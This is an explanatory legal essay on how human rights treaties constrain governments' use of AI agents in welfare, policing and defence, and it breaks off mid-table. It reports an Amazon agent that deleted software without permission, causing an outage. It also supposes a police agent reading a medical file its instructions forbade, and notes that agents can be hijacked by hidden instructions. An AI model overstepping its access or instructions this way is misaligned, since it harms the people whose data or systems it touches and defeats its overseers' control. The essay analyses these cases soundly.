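# Human rights treaties as a limit on how governments use frontier AI

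## How human rights treaties bind governments, and what AI agents now do for them

A human rights treaty is an agreement in which states set out how each of them will treat the people under its power. Most of the important ones date from the decades after the Second World War, and their drafters had police officers, prison guards and censors in mind, but the wording is general enough to cover newer methods. The right to respect for correspondence, for example, applies whether an official opens a person's letters or a program reads their email. In 2025 and 2026 governments began to use AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools such as databases and email, for work in public offices, police forces and defence ministries. How far the treaties restrain that work depends partly on the technology, but first on much older legal rules on how treaties bind states.

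### How a state joins a treaty

A state usually joins a human rights treaty in two steps. First its representative signs the treaty, which shows support for the text and obliges the state to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Later the state ratifies it, often after a vote in parliament, and only ratification commits the state to the treaty's duties. The treaty must also enter into force, which commonly happens once a set number of states have ratified it.

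A government can take years to ratify a treaty it has signed. The United States signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) in 1977 and ratified it in 1992. China signed it in 1998 and has not ratified it. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of how many governments a treaty binds.

Five treaties matter most here:

- The European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR, 1950) binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the European Union. People who have tried their national courts without success can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg (the Strasbourg Court), whose judgments bind the state concerned.
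- The ICCPR (1966) is the main worldwide treaty on civil liberties, with more than 170 parties. A body of independent experts, the Human Rights Committee, monitors it.
- The American Convention on Human Rights (1969) covers much of Latin America and has its own court in Costa Rica. The United States signed it and never ratified.
- The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights (1981) binds nearly every African state. It has a commission and a court, though individuals can sue directly only the few states that have accepted that route.
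- The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law (the AI Convention, 2024) is the first binding international treaty on AI. Ten parties, including the European Union and the United States, signed it on the day it opened, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a background paper that the Court's registry wrote and that does not bind the judges.

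The newest treaty, the AI Convention, relies heavily on the older ones. According to its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), it aims to apply each party's existing human rights obligations to AI systems, from design to retirement, and no provision is meant to create new human rights or human rights obligations. Someone who objects to what a government's AI agent did will therefore usually rely on a right that is decades old.

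### What a state owes, and to whom

A few treaty rights are absolute. No purpose justifies torture or slavery, even in war. Most of the rights an AI agent is likely to affect are qualified, which means that a state may restrict them if it meets set conditions. Article 8 of the ECHR, for example, protects private and family life, home and correspondence. A state may interfere with (that is, restrict) this right if the interference has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society for a listed purpose, such as national security or the prevention of crime. In privacy cases, the government therefore often concedes that it interfered and argues that it was justified. An agent's search through a suspect's messages can interfere with Article 8 and still be lawful.

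Human rights treaties give the state three duties. It must respect rights, which means its own officials must not violate them. It must protect people against violations by others, including companies. And it must provide a remedy, which means a national authority must be able to examine an arguable complaint and provide redress. If a benefits office uses an agent, the first duty covers a wrongful refusal by the office, the second covers a supplier that misuses claimants' files, and the third covers the claimant's route to a tribunal. The third duty may be the hardest to meet when the state uses software, because a person who never learns that an agent sorted their file has no reason to complain about it.

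### Getting a treaty into a national courtroom

Ratifying a treaty binds a state towards other states and, if the treaty has a court, exposes the state to that court's judgments. It does not always give people rights they can enforce in domestic courts. In the Netherlands, a claimant can rely on many treaty rights before an ordinary judge, and the constitution requires the judge to set aside a Dutch statute that conflicts with them. In the United Kingdom, the government can ratify a treaty, but only Parliament can change the law that the courts apply, so a claimant can sue on a treaty right only once a statute provides for it.

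For the ECHR that statute is the Human Rights Act 1998. Britain had ratified the ECHR in 1951, but British judges could not enforce it directly for almost half a century. Since October 2000 the Act has made it unlawful for a public authority, such as a police force or a ministry, to act incompatibly with most ECHR rights, unless another statute requires it to. A court can cancel the decision, order the authority to stop, or award damages. Judges must interpret statutes compatibly with ECHR rights as far as they can. If they cannot, the higher courts may declare the statute incompatible, but it stays in force until Parliament or ministers amend it.

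The Act therefore strongly constrains a police force that deploys an AI agent on its own initiative, but it constrains a deployment much less if Parliament has authorised it in clear words. The Act also covers only the ECHR. The United Kingdom has ratified the ICCPR too, but no equivalent Act lets a claimant sue under it.

### What a general-purpose AI agent is

A general-purpose AI agent is a system built on a broadly capable AI model that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as databases, email and code. Governments use the word "agent" loosely. One of the few official attempts to sort these systems is *Deutschland kann KI* ("Germany can do AI"), a report by Germany's federal digital ministry (BMDS) on a round of municipal trials. It distinguishes three levels. Reactive assistants turn an input into an output, for example a recording into minutes. Steered agents plan their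 own intermediate steps and use outside tools, within fixed limits. Highly autonomous systems read from and write to other software on their own, pursue an overall goal, and work around errors. Only the second and third levels fit the definition of an agent given here.

A single-purpose tool does one fixed task. A face matcher compares a face with a list and returns a score, and a fraud model rates a benefit claim. Testers can run either on known cases and publish an error rate. By contrast, an agent told to find out whether a household still qualifies for support might open a tax record, read bank statements, write to the landlord and draft a refusal, in an order that nobody specified in advance. An error rate for an agent therefore means little unless the testers also state which task it was given and which tools it had.

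In such tasks, one system also draws on many sources of data. The President of Ukraine's *The Ministry of Digital Transformation Team Presented New Digital Service Projects* (2025), which announced the government assistant Diia.AI, lists checking data in state registers among its functions. For privacy law, the use of many sources probably matters more than how capable the model is, because the state collected the data in each register for a separate purpose.

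An AI system's behaviour can also change over time. The United Kingdom's GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions from official guidance, is closer to a chatbot than to an agent, but its construction is typical. It runs on Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon's Bedrock platform, and its builders designed it to take new models as they appear (*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government*, 2026). A legal assessment of this year's version may therefore not hold for next year's. Agents can also behave unexpectedly even when the model hasn't changed. Breaking Defense (2026), citing the Financial Times, describes an agent at Amazon Web Services that reportedly chose to upgrade a piece of software by deleting it and starting again. The agent didn't need human permission to do this, and the resulting outage lasted 13 hours.

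Another difference, as in the GOV.UK example, is that the state often does not make the model its agent runs on, and the supplier may have its own terms about permitted uses.

The AI Convention still covers agents. The Council of Europe describes the treaty's definition of AI as broad, and the definition distinguishes AI from simpler software that follows only rules written by people. Agents built on language models count as AI under this definition, although the drafters did not mention them by name when explaining it.

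### What governments have them doing

Germany offers the best-documented case in welfare. From March to May 2026, 19 municipalities ran 20 pilots with products from nine start-ups. DigitalService's *Agentic AI Hub*, a project page from the federal government's software company, describes the purpose as moving routine work to autonomous systems that review requests, analyse documents and prepare proposals for decisions. Nettetal tested AI agents for housing benefit, and Cologne, Heinsberg and two Berlin districts tested them for help with the cost of long-term care.

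The BMDS states that caseworkers kept the final decision in every pilot, that no system decided a case or issued a notice by itself, and that the housing-benefit system still required a second person to check. It reports that staff time on a care application fell from 260 to 180 minutes, and the whole procedure from 85 days to 47. The ministry gives identical figures for every site, which suggests they are a pooled average. In the district of Borken, a system that the ministry places in its most autonomous class reached 76.7% accuracy in separating, naming and classifying documents and 60% in checking applicants' assets, against a target of above 90%. At that level of accuracy the caseworker's check is essential, and the ministry itself wants staff trained against "automation bias", the habit of accepting a machine's suggestion without thinking about it.

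Whether the caseworker really decides is already a political issue. *Agentische KI und vollständige Verwaltungsentscheidungsprozesse in der Bundesverwaltung* (Jünger and Rupp, 2026), a parliamentary question from the opposition party AfD, asked how the government ensures that the human does more than confirm a result the AI has already settled. The source is partisan, but the question is a good one. The document also cites an earlier government answer, which said that supporting human staff comes first for now and that whether AI could ever run a whole decision process depends on several factors, including the legal basis for processing data and the effect on fundamental rights.

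Ukraine's assistant goes further and completes the service. A user writes that they need an income certificate and receives it in their personal account, according to *Diia.AI* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. The mobile version added residency certificates and payment of traffic fines. *Diia.AI on mobile*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, describes the agent as an open beta test that is "still learning", built on Google's Gemini, with personal data kept inside the state's own secured systems. The citizen who asked for the result is naturally the first to check it, which is tolerable for a certificate but would not be for a refusal. Britain plans something similar. Anthropic is working with the government on an agentic GOV.UK assistant that will guide people through official processes, starting with jobseekers.

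Police forces have disclosed less ambitious uses. Two English forces began trialling an assistant called Bobbi in November 2025, according to Police Professional's *Forces first in the UK to trial new AI virtual assistant* (2025). Essex Police limits its own "Agent Bobbi" to answering low-risk, non-emergency enquiries from approved articles, according to its privacy notice (Essex Police, 2026). The system makes no policing decisions and can pass a conversation to a member of staff. Despite its name, it is closer to a chatbot than to a general-purpose agent.

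The more consequential police work is in investigations. *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* (2026), a British government announcement, sets out pilots in up to ten forces in 2026–27 to triage, disclose and summarise digital evidence, with expansion to all forces in 2027. The government promises independent tests for accuracy and bias and a public register of tools, and the National Police Chiefs' Council says in *New AI centre to free up frontline time* that human judgement will remain central. Neither document calls these tools agents, but a system that selects which of a suspect's messages an officer reads influences the case even if it makes no decisions.

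Governments use agents on a much larger scale in security. The US Department of War (the Defense Department's name since September 2025) has launched a network of agents that continuously scan defence intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says that the network does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. It promises testing and oversight but names no outside body to do either. The department's *Launch of Agent Designer* announced that all three million personnel can now build agents for multi-step tasks and share them with their teams for immediate use. That short notice does not specify who checks an agent before it is used.

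Each of these governments that describes a consequential use of AI agents also promises that a person makes the decision. Legal disputes are therefore likely to be about what the person's check involved and what the agent read before the person saw anything.

### When a treaty counts as a limit

A treaty limits a government's use of AI if it leads the government to stop or change that use, or to compensate people for it, when the government would not otherwise have done so. Examples are a police force that withdraws an AI agent after losing in court, a ministry that cuts the number of registers an agent may open because its lawyers expect to lose a case, and a state that pays a claimant whose benefit it wrongly cut off. A judgment that the government ignores does not count as a limit.

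In 2008, in *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain had violated Article 8 by keeping the fingerprints and DNA of people who had not been convicted. Parliament replaced the rules in 2012. The Court also said in its judgment that a state claiming a pioneer role in new technology bears a special responsibility for striking the right balance, and its registry opened a 2024 paper on AI with that line. The ruling was about police databases, so applying it to a government that advertises the world's first national AI agent is an inference, though a fairly natural one.

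The test is difficult to apply because it depends on whether a government "would otherwise have gone ahead". German caseworkers kept the final say in the 2026 pilots, but the European Convention on Human Rights may have added nothing. The government's conditions for going further also include the human oversight required by the European Union's AI Act, and Germany's own constitution protects fundamental rights. The convention's influence could also be missed, because when a ministry's lawyers quietly drop a proposal on human rights grounds, there is no judgment to count. The cases that can be counted are mostly about face recognition, fraud scores and the interception of messages, and a court could still reject any argument for extending them to AI agents.

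## When a treaty covers what a government's AI agent does

Someone who complains that a government's AI agent violated their rights has to establish two things before a court considers whether the right was violated. The agent's act must legally count as the state's act, which lawyers call attribution. The person must also have been within the state's jurisdiction, the link between a state and a person that makes the state's treaty duties apply. If a city runs an agent on its own residents' files, neither point is likely to be disputed much. Disputes are more likely when a company runs the agent, when the agent does something nobody told it to do, or when the person lives abroad.

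### The rules on whose act it is

Human rights courts borrow their rules on attribution from general international law. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, wrote those rules down in 2001 in its articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but states and courts widely accept them as a statement of customary law. Four of them matter for AI agents:

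- **Article 4.** The conduct of a state organ is the conduct of the state, whatever the organ's function or rank, and whether it belongs to central or local government.
- **Article 5.** The same goes for a person or body that is not an organ but that national law empowers to exercise governmental authority, as long as it is acting in that capacity. A private security firm with legal powers over prisoners is an example.
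- **Article 7.** If an organ or an empowered body exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions while acting in its official capacity, its conduct still counts as the state's.
- **Article 8** (unrelated to the privacy right of the same number in the ECHR). A private person's conduct counts as the state's if the person acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

Attribution does not depend on intent, which helps claimants when the act involves AI. As International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) points out, it may be extremely difficult to tell whether an autonomous system's harmful effects were intended, foreseeable or accidental.

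### An agent that a police force runs

A municipality is a state organ, and so is a police force, even where it is independent of ministers. If one of the German towns that tested AI agents for housing benefit wrongly refused a claim, Germany would have to answer for the refusal at the European Court of Human Rights. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), a paper on military cyber operations, applies Article 4 to autonomous systems just as directly, so once a state organ deploys the system, it doesn't matter who or what carried out the act. On that view, when a police force's AI agent searches a suspect's messages, the search is an act of the state.

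Some scholars think this is too quick, because the Commission's commentary describes an act of state as involving "some action or omission by a human being or group". Boutin (2023), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, argues that if an operator formally supervises a system but can't meaningfully influence what it does, the operator's conduct may not be a sufficient basis for attribution. What the system does is still attributable to the state, because the relevant human conduct is then the decision to adopt and deploy it, and the people who made that decision also belong to state organs. Boutin is writing about armed forces, but her argument extends easily to a caseworker who approves every proposal an agent makes.

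When a public body runs an AI agent itself, attributing the agent's actions to the state should rarely be a serious obstacle to applying a human rights treaty. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), software matched intercepted messages against search terms before any analyst saw them. The Strasbourg Court treated that automated stage as part of the state's interference with privacy, without looking for a human act behind each match. The software was much simpler than an AI agent, but the Court's reasoning did not depend on that.

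### An agent that a contractor runs

International law does not directly bind companies, as the non-profit Partnership on AI notes. A claimant who objects to a contractor's conduct must therefore connect it to the state.

Article 5 is of limited use here because it covers a company only if national law has given that company public power. It would cover a company with statutory power to decide benefit claims, but probably not one that hosts an agent and sends draft decisions to an official. In the second case, the official's signature on the decision is still an act of the state under Article 4.

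That leaves Article 8, under which a claimant needs to show only one of instructions, direction or control, but it must relate to the particular act. The International Court of Justice set a strict test for control in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), requiring effective control of the operations in which abuses happened. The United States had financed and equipped the contra rebels and helped to plan their operations, but the court held that this was not enough to make the rebels' abuses American acts.

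Instructions are usually easier to prove because public contracts tend to contain them. If a ministry pays a company to search claimants' bank records with an AI agent, the company is acting on the ministry's instructions, and the search is attributable to the state. If the company then keeps the records to train its own model, it is probably acting for itself, and the claimant has to argue that the state failed in its duty to protect people from the company.

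The Strasbourg Court also said in *Costello-Roberts v. the United Kingdom* (1993) that a state cannot absolve itself of responsibility by delegating its obligations to private bodies. The case was about corporal punishment in a private school, and the pupil lost on the facts. National courts can be less favorable to claimants. In 2007 the House of Lords held, by three votes to two, that a private care home was not performing a public function under the Human Rights Act when it looked after a resident placed there by the council. Parliament reversed the result the next year, but only for care services, so a contractor that runs an AI agent for the welfare system could still argue against a British claimant that it is not performing a public function.

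The AI Convention has a simpler rule. It obliges each party to apply the treaty to AI activities by public authorities "or private actors acting on their behalf" (Council of Europe, 2024). Its explanatory report defines a public authority as any public-law entity at any level, including municipalities, and any private person exercising official powers. The report adds that private actors are covered when an authority delegates its responsibilities to them or directs them to act, for example under a contract. Nobody would have to prove effective control of a particular search. However, the report states that it is not an authoritative interpretation, and the rule determines only what the AI Convention covers, so a claimant who relies on the ECHR or the ICCPR still needs the ordinary rules.

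### An agent that exceeds its instructions

Suppose a police force tells an AI agent to check a suspect's address. The agent finds that its login also opens a health database, and it reads the suspect's medical file, although its written instructions forbade this.

The state would clearly be responsible if a human officer had done the same. The best-known case behind Article 7 is *Caire* (1929), in which two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national, failed, took him to a barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible even though the officers were committing a crime, because they had used their official status and the means that came with it. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights applied the same rule in *Velásquez Rodríguez v. Honduras* (1988). Spain had argued in 1898 that without such a rule, victims would usually have no way to prove whether an official had acted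 on orders.

That reason applies at least as well to software. A claimant rarely sees an AI agent's instructions or logs, and a government agency could always reply that the agent had exceeded its instructions. The main limit on Article 7 is that a state is not responsible for what its officials do as private individuals. This limit would seldom matter for an AI agent, which has no private capacity. The nearest equivalent may be when an outsider takes over the agent by hiding instructions in a document it reads.

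The wording is the problem. Article 7 covers an organ, a person or an entity, and software looks more like a tool that one of these uses. *Treaty-Following AI*, a proposal for agents that obey treaties by design, collects the arguments for a wider reading:

- The legal scholar Samuli Haataja notes that the articles refer to "entities", a word that could include autonomous software.
- Magdalena Pacholska, who writes on autonomous weapons, would treat the most autonomous ones as "state agents" in an older legal sense. The International Court of Justice used that sense in 1949 for "any person through whom" an organisation acts.
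- The commentary requires only "some" human action, and a human normally deploys and prompts the agent.
- If all this fails, Article 8 might apply, since a state can stop software in the middle of a task, which it can rarely do with a militia.

The last argument is strongest when the state owns the servers. When a supplier hosts the model, the supplier controls whether it is shut down, though the agency can still cut off the model's access to the agency's databases.

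In *Who Let the Bots Out* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Rohit Gupta rejects the wider reading, arguing that the organs and entities in the articles are always ultimately human beings, so Article 7 covers the commander who approved a system, not the system itself. Pacholska concedes that treating software as an organ would be new law. Boutin is also reluctant to call an AI system an agent of the state, because that implies it has a will of its own, and she would rather keep responsibility with people. Gupta criticises Boutin for relying on causation, which the law of state responsibility does not require, and for absolving the state when a system is fully autonomous. The first criticism is fair, but the second is too harsh, since Boutin leaves open attribution under Article 8 and concludes that there is no responsibility gap.

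For the medical file, the claimant may not need to win this argument. The police force gave a system access to a health database and set it to work, which is the conduct of a state organ under Article 4. A state cannot disown that conduct by pointing to an internal instruction that the system ignored. This seems to be the claimant's safest argument, but it is still an inference from cases about human officers.

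Gupta prefers to rely on due diligence, the duty to take reasonable steps to prevent violations, whoever or whatever commits them. Its weakness, Gupta admits, is that a state can plead that it made its best efforts or that nobody could have foreseen what an opaque model would do. If reading the file was the state's own act, the force must justify the reading, however carefully it tested the agent beforehand. If the only question is due diligence, a force that tested the agent and restricted its access could defeat the claim even though the agent read the file.

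Due diligence is more useful earlier, when a state is developing or buying an AI system. Boutin argues that a state can breach its duties at that point if it doesn't make sure that a military AI system can comply with the law, even if nobody has been harmed. An individual who complains to the European Court of Human Rights generally has to show that they are a victim, so other states or national regulators would probably have to enforce this duty.

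If a contractor's agent had read the medical file, the claimant would be in a weaker position. Article 7 does not cover private parties who merely act on a state's instructions. If the instructions were lawful, the state is generally not responsible when those parties carry them out unlawfully, though this depends on whether the overreach was incidental to the task or clearly went beyond it. The same mistake is therefore easier to attribute to the state if the police run the agent themselves, which gives governments an incentive to outsource to avoid responsibility.

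### People outside the state's territory

The ECHR obliges each state to secure the treaty's rights to everyone "within their jurisdiction". Nationality doesn't matter, so France owes these duties to a Brazilian tourist in Paris. Jurisdiction is ordinarily limited to a state's own territory, but the Strasbourg Court makes exceptions where a state controls foreign territory or where its officials exercise authority and control over people abroad, as British soldiers did in Basra (*Al-Skeini v. the United Kingdom*, 2011). An AI agent that remotely reads the email of a foreigner abroad does not easily fit either exception.

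The European Court of Human Rights avoided this difficulty in *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023). Joshua Wieder lived in Florida and Claudio Guarnieri in Berlin. Both believed that British intelligence had collected their communications through bulk interception, which gathers large quantities of communications without a named target so that they can be searched later. The British tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance refused to examine their claims because the two men were outside the country. The government argued before the European Court that they were outside the UK's jurisdiction.

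The Court disagreed, without creating a new exception. It held that the interference happened in the United Kingdom, where the agencies intercepted, searched, examined and used the messages. The Court compared this to a search of a house whose owner is abroad, which nobody would seriously say took place outside the state's territory. It found a violation of the right to privacy. The Court awarded the two men €33,155 in costs but no damages, because it considered the finding of a violation sufficient, according to PILA's *European Court of Human Rights rules that the United Kingdom's bulk interception* (2023).

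By inference, the ECHR also protects a person in Florida whose messages a British agency's AI agent searches on a server in Britain. It is much less clear whether the ECHR applies if the agent logs in to a computer abroad and works there. Privacy International and others brought a complaint about British hacking of foreign devices, but in 2020 the Court dismissed it because they had not first used the remedies available in Britain. In *Duarte Agostinho v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), a climate case, the Court refused to find jurisdiction merely because a state's conduct affected people's interests abroad. The place where the processing happens may therefore decide a case, even though a cloud provider can move the work from one country to another.

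### The dispute over the ICCPR

Under the ICCPR, a state owes its duties to individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States reads the "and" to mean that a person must meet both conditions, so the treaty does not apply to what the government does to people abroad. The Human Rights Committee rejects this reading, and in General Comment 31 (2004) it extended the duties to anyone within a state's power or effective control, even outside the state's territory. The International Court of Justice also held in 2004 that the treaty can apply to a state's acts abroad. Harold Koh, then the State Department's chief lawyer, concluded in a 2010 memorandum that the American position was untenable, but the government repeated that position to the Committee in 2014.

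General Comment 36 (2018) goes further, though only for the right to life. It covers people abroad when a state's military or other activities affect their right to life in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. An agent that helps commanders choose targets could easily meet that test, but one that only compiles a profile would not, unless the Committee extended the test to privacy. General comments are also not binding, so a government can openly disagree with the Committee, as the United States has.

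### One profile, three states

Suppose an immigration agency in state A wants to check a visa applicant who lives in state C. It uses a company's AI agent, which runs in a data centre in state B. The agent searches the applicant's social media and earlier visa files and writes a risk profile. An official in A reads the profile and refuses the visa.

The profile is clearly attributable to A, because the agency is an organ of A and the company compiled the profile on the agency's instructions. If the company later sold a copy to an insurer, the sale would probably be the company's own act. Hosting alone does not make the profile an act of B, but B has jurisdiction over what happens in the data centre and could be responsible if its authorities knew of a violation and let it happen. In *El-Masri v. Macedonia* (2012), the Strasbourg Court held Macedonia responsible for what CIA officers did to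 a man at Skopje airport with the connivance of its authorities. That case is very different from a routine hosting contract that no official in B knows about.

Jurisdiction is harder to establish, because the applicant has never been to A. If A is a party to the ECHR, the applicant can cite *Wieder and Guarnieri* and argue that an official examined and used the profile in A. A can reply that the agent did the searching in B, whereas all the work in *Wieder and Guarnieri* took place in Britain. The applicant probably has the better argument as long as an official in A reads the profile and acts on it. But the more of the task the agent completes in B, the weaker the link to A's territory. The Court could avoid that result by looking at where the agency gave its instructions, but this would be a new step.

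If A is the United States, the applicant can rely only on the ICCPR, and the American government would reply that it owes no duties under the treaty to someone in C. The Committee's test is wider, but it is uncertain whether holding a profile of a person places that person within a government's "power or effective control".

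## The legal test for interfering with a right, applied to an AI agent

Once a claimant has shown that an agent's search was an act of the state, and that the state owed them a duty, a court applying Article 8 of the ECHR asks whether the search interfered with the claimant's privacy. If it did, the state must show that the interference was "in accordance with the law", served a purpose listed in Article 8, and was "necessary in a democratic society". According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 8 of the Convention* (2024), a measure that was not in accordance with the law violates Article 8 whatever its purpose, and the Court need not consider the other two conditions.

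The European Court of Human Rights does not seem to have applied this test to a general-purpose AI agent yet. Its *Article 8*, a running list of notable cases, goes up to 5 November 2026, and none of the 50 newest entries mentions AI. The best substitute is the case law on police databases, especially *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008).

### Is there an interference?

British police took fingerprints and DNA from S., an 11-year-old boy accused of attempted robbery, and from Michael Marper, who was accused of harassing his partner. A court acquitted the boy and prosecutors dropped the case against Marper, but the police kept the data with no time limit, as British law allowed. The government argued that merely keeping the data did not interfere with anyone's private life.

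The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on case-law of the Convention* explains, in its volume on data protection, that keeping a person's cell samples is an interference in itself because the samples contain so much personal information. This is true even if the authorities extract only a small part of that information and the person suffers no immediate harm. The Court also found that keeping a DNA profile is an interference, although the profile is coded information that people can read only with a computer. A government would therefore struggle to argue that an AI agent's search of a file doesn't interfere with privacy if no official reads the file.

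Police work with personal data nearly always passes this first step. Even public information can fall under Article 8 if the authorities collect and store it systematically. One of the few exceptions is *Mehmedovic v. Switzerland* (2018), in which investigators had by chance collected a little information about a woman that was irrelevant to their investigation.

### Does it have an adequate basis in law?

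The legality requirement has two parts. First, a rule of national law must permit the interference. The second part is more demanding and concerns the quality of that rule. People must be able to find it, it must give them a fair idea of when and on what conditions the authorities may act, and it must protect them against arbitrary use. A person doesn't need to be able to predict exactly when the police will search that person's records, and the Court accepts that statutes are often somewhat vague.

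The European Court of Human Rights is reluctant to accept rules that the public cannot read as a legal basis for interfering with a right. In *Nuh Uzun and Others v. Turkey* (2022), it found a violation where prisons had scanned inmates' letters and uploaded them to a government server under unpublished ministry instructions. An AI agent's standing instructions, which set out what it should do and avoid, are usually unpublished too. This suggests that they can help a police force obey the law but can't supply a missing legal basis.

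The Court also objects to powers without limits. In *Vig v. Hungary* (2021), it found that the law on "enhanced" identity checks put no real restriction on the police and provided no real review of their actions. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), a facial recognition case, it had strong doubts about a law that seemed to permit the use of biometric data in connection with any kind of court proceedings.

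### Is it necessary for a legitimate aim?

The third step rarely decides a case. The government has to show that it had a listed aim, but the list includes preventing crime, protecting national security and protecting the country's economic well-being, so most uses of an agent by a public authority would serve at least one listed aim. Governments occasionally fail this step, as Romania did when it could not justify letting journalists publish pictures of a man in pre-trial detention (*Toma v. Romania*, 2009).

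Most of the argument is about necessity. The state must show a "pressing social need", give relevant and sufficient reasons, and keep the interference proportionate to its aim. Usefulness alone is not enough. In *S. and Marper* the Court accepted that the United Kingdom's DNA database helped to detect crime, but still ruled against the country. The police could indefinitely keep the DNA of anyone they suspected of a recordable offence, whatever the suspect's age and however minor the offence. The Court called this power "blanket and indiscriminate". The Grand Chamber, the panel of 17 judges that hears the most important cases, was unanimous, according to the European Court of Human Rights' press release, *Grand Chamber Judgment S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008).

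A narrower scheme can pass the test. In *P.N. v. Germany* (2020), the Court found no violation where police had photographed and fingerprinted a man with earlier convictions who was facing new proceedings. The police were to delete the data after five years, and German law provided for a review of his individual case. But France lost *M.K. v. France* (2013), after its courts had reasoned that investigators benefit from the fullest possible fingerprint database. People will make much the same argument for giving an agent access to one more register, since more data usually does improve the results.

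### The margin of appreciation

The Court leaves national authorities some room for judgment, called the margin of appreciation, and intervenes when they go beyond it. The margin is wider in national security cases, for purely financial data, and where European states disagree about how to protect an interest. It is narrower when the data concern an intimate part of someone's life or identity, such as health, genetics or political opinions. It also narrowed in *Khelili v. Switzerland* (2011), where automatic processing made a damaging police entry about a woman's supposed occupation much easier to find and pass on. The same reasoning probably extends to AI agents, because they make scattered records easier to find and combine.

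The statement about pioneers in *S. and Marper* belongs to this part of the test. Most European states limited how long the police could keep the DNA of people they had not convicted, and such agreement normally narrows the margin. The United Kingdom replied that the comparison was unimportant because it was "in the vanguard" of using DNA to detect crime, as Out-Law News reported. The Court responded that pioneers have a special responsibility. This stopped the government from using its technical lead as a reason to discount what its neighbours did, but it did not create a separate or stricter test.

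It is uncertain how much this helps someone who complains about an AI agent. European states have no settled practice on police use of AI agents that a pioneer could depart from, and a lack of consensus usually favours the government. But a government that was first to give an agent this kind of access could hardly justify having no rules by pointing out that other countries have none.

### Using lawfully collected data for something else

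An AI agent is useful to a government largely because it can combine records that different offices collected for different reasons. The leading case on such reuse is the European Court of Human Rights' Grand Chamber judgment in *Ships Waste Oil Collector B.V. and Others v. the Netherlands* (2025), which concerned wiretaps.

Dutch investigators suspected a waste company in the port of Rotterdam of forging documents and breaking environmental law. They tapped its employees' phones with a judge's permission and heard them apparently fixing prices with a competitor, Ships Waste Oil Collector, which was not a target of the taps. A prosecutor passed transcripts to the competition authority, which had no power to tap phones itself. The authority fined Ships Waste €834,000. It also gave investigators search terms to run through the entire criminal file, and those searches produced more transcripts.

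The Court held that passing on the transcripts was a separate interference from the original tapping, because more people learned what was in them and new proceedings could follow. A state therefore has to justify the reuse even if it collected the data lawfully. The Court also set out minimum safeguards for passing intercepted material to another law-enforcement authority:

- The state must have collected the material in a way that complies with the ECHR.
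- National law must set out clearly when the transfer may happen and how much discretion officials have.
- The law must regulate how the recipient examines, stores, uses, passes on and destroys the material.
- A court or another independent body must be able to review the transfer and the use effectively.

The companies still lost. Dutch law allowed transfers for the "enforcement of legislation" when a compelling general interest required them. The majority found this clear enough and did not require an independent body to approve transfers in advance. Price-fixing was serious, and the transcripts contained only business conversations. The Court said the margin of appreciation depends on the content of the data, so it is wider for business information than for someone's intimate life, whether the claimant is a company or a person.

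The prosecutor's paperwork was the weakest part of the government's case. One authorisation was a handwritten note approving the transfer, and several later ones had only "For approval" above a signature. The Court considered written reasons, even short ones, desirable, but held that the Dutch courts had made up for their absence by assessing the transfers afresh.

The Court found no violation by 12 votes to 5 for Ships Waste and two parent companies of the firm whose phones were tapped, but by only 10 votes to 7 for a second group, the Janssen de Jong companies. Ward (2025) observes in *Ships Waste Oil Collector B.V. and Others v Netherlands* that the dissents are mostly about safeguards. Judge Arnardóttir and two colleagues thought "enforcement of legislation" was far too broad because it set no minimum level of seriousness and left the list of recipients open. They also argued that a court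 which supplies the reasons years later has the benefit of hindsight. Judges Guyomar and Ravarani joined the dissenters only for the Janssen companies, because competition officials had seen transcripts and received a CD of about thirty conversations before the prosecutor authorised anything.

The result gives governments some reassurance, but the reasons for it give them less. A judge had authorised the taps, a prosecutor chose what to hand over, and none of the material handed over was sensitive. These conditions may all be absent when an AI agent has its own login to another office's database. The minimum safeguards concern intercepted communications, so extending them to benefits or custody records is an inference. However, the Court's reason for treating reuse as a separate interference fits those records well.

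### An invented example: "find likely suspects"

The following case is invented. Burglars have broken into eleven warehouses in three months. A police force in a state bound by the ECHR gives an AI agent access to vehicle, custody, social media and benefits records, and a detective asks it to find likely suspects.

The agent starts with 6,200 vehicles that roadside cameras recorded near the warehouses on the nights in question. It compares the registered owners with custody records and finds 140 people whom the police have arrested before. It then reads their social media posts, checks their benefits files for signs of unexplained money, and returns a ranked list of twelve names. The fourth is a delivery driver whom the police once arrested for theft and released without charge. Officers search his home and find nothing.

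**Interference.** The driver could easily show an interference, because the agent collected and combined information about him and singled him out, and the police acted on the result. If *Ships Waste* extends to these records, opening his benefits file for a criminal investigation was a separate interference from the benefits office's original collection. The thousands of drivers whom the agent ruled out have a weaker case. The police could compare them to the woman in *Mehmedovic*, but the agent examined their movements deliberately in a search for suspects, so a court would probably find a slight interference.

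**Basis in law.** A general statutory duty to investigate crime would probably not be enough for a search of this breadth. The force would be much safer with published rules that state which offences justify using the agent, who can authorise it, which databases it may open and for what purpose. The rules could differ by database:

| Records | Main legal concern | A limit that would help |
|---|---|---|
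| Vehicle | They show where people went, though they reveal less than a tapped phone | Only cameras near the warehouses, for the hours of the burglaries |
| Custody | They include people whom nobody ever charged | Exclude arrests without a charge unless a senior officer records a reason |
| Social media | Posts can reveal politics, religion or union membership | Only people whom other evidence already links to a warehouse |
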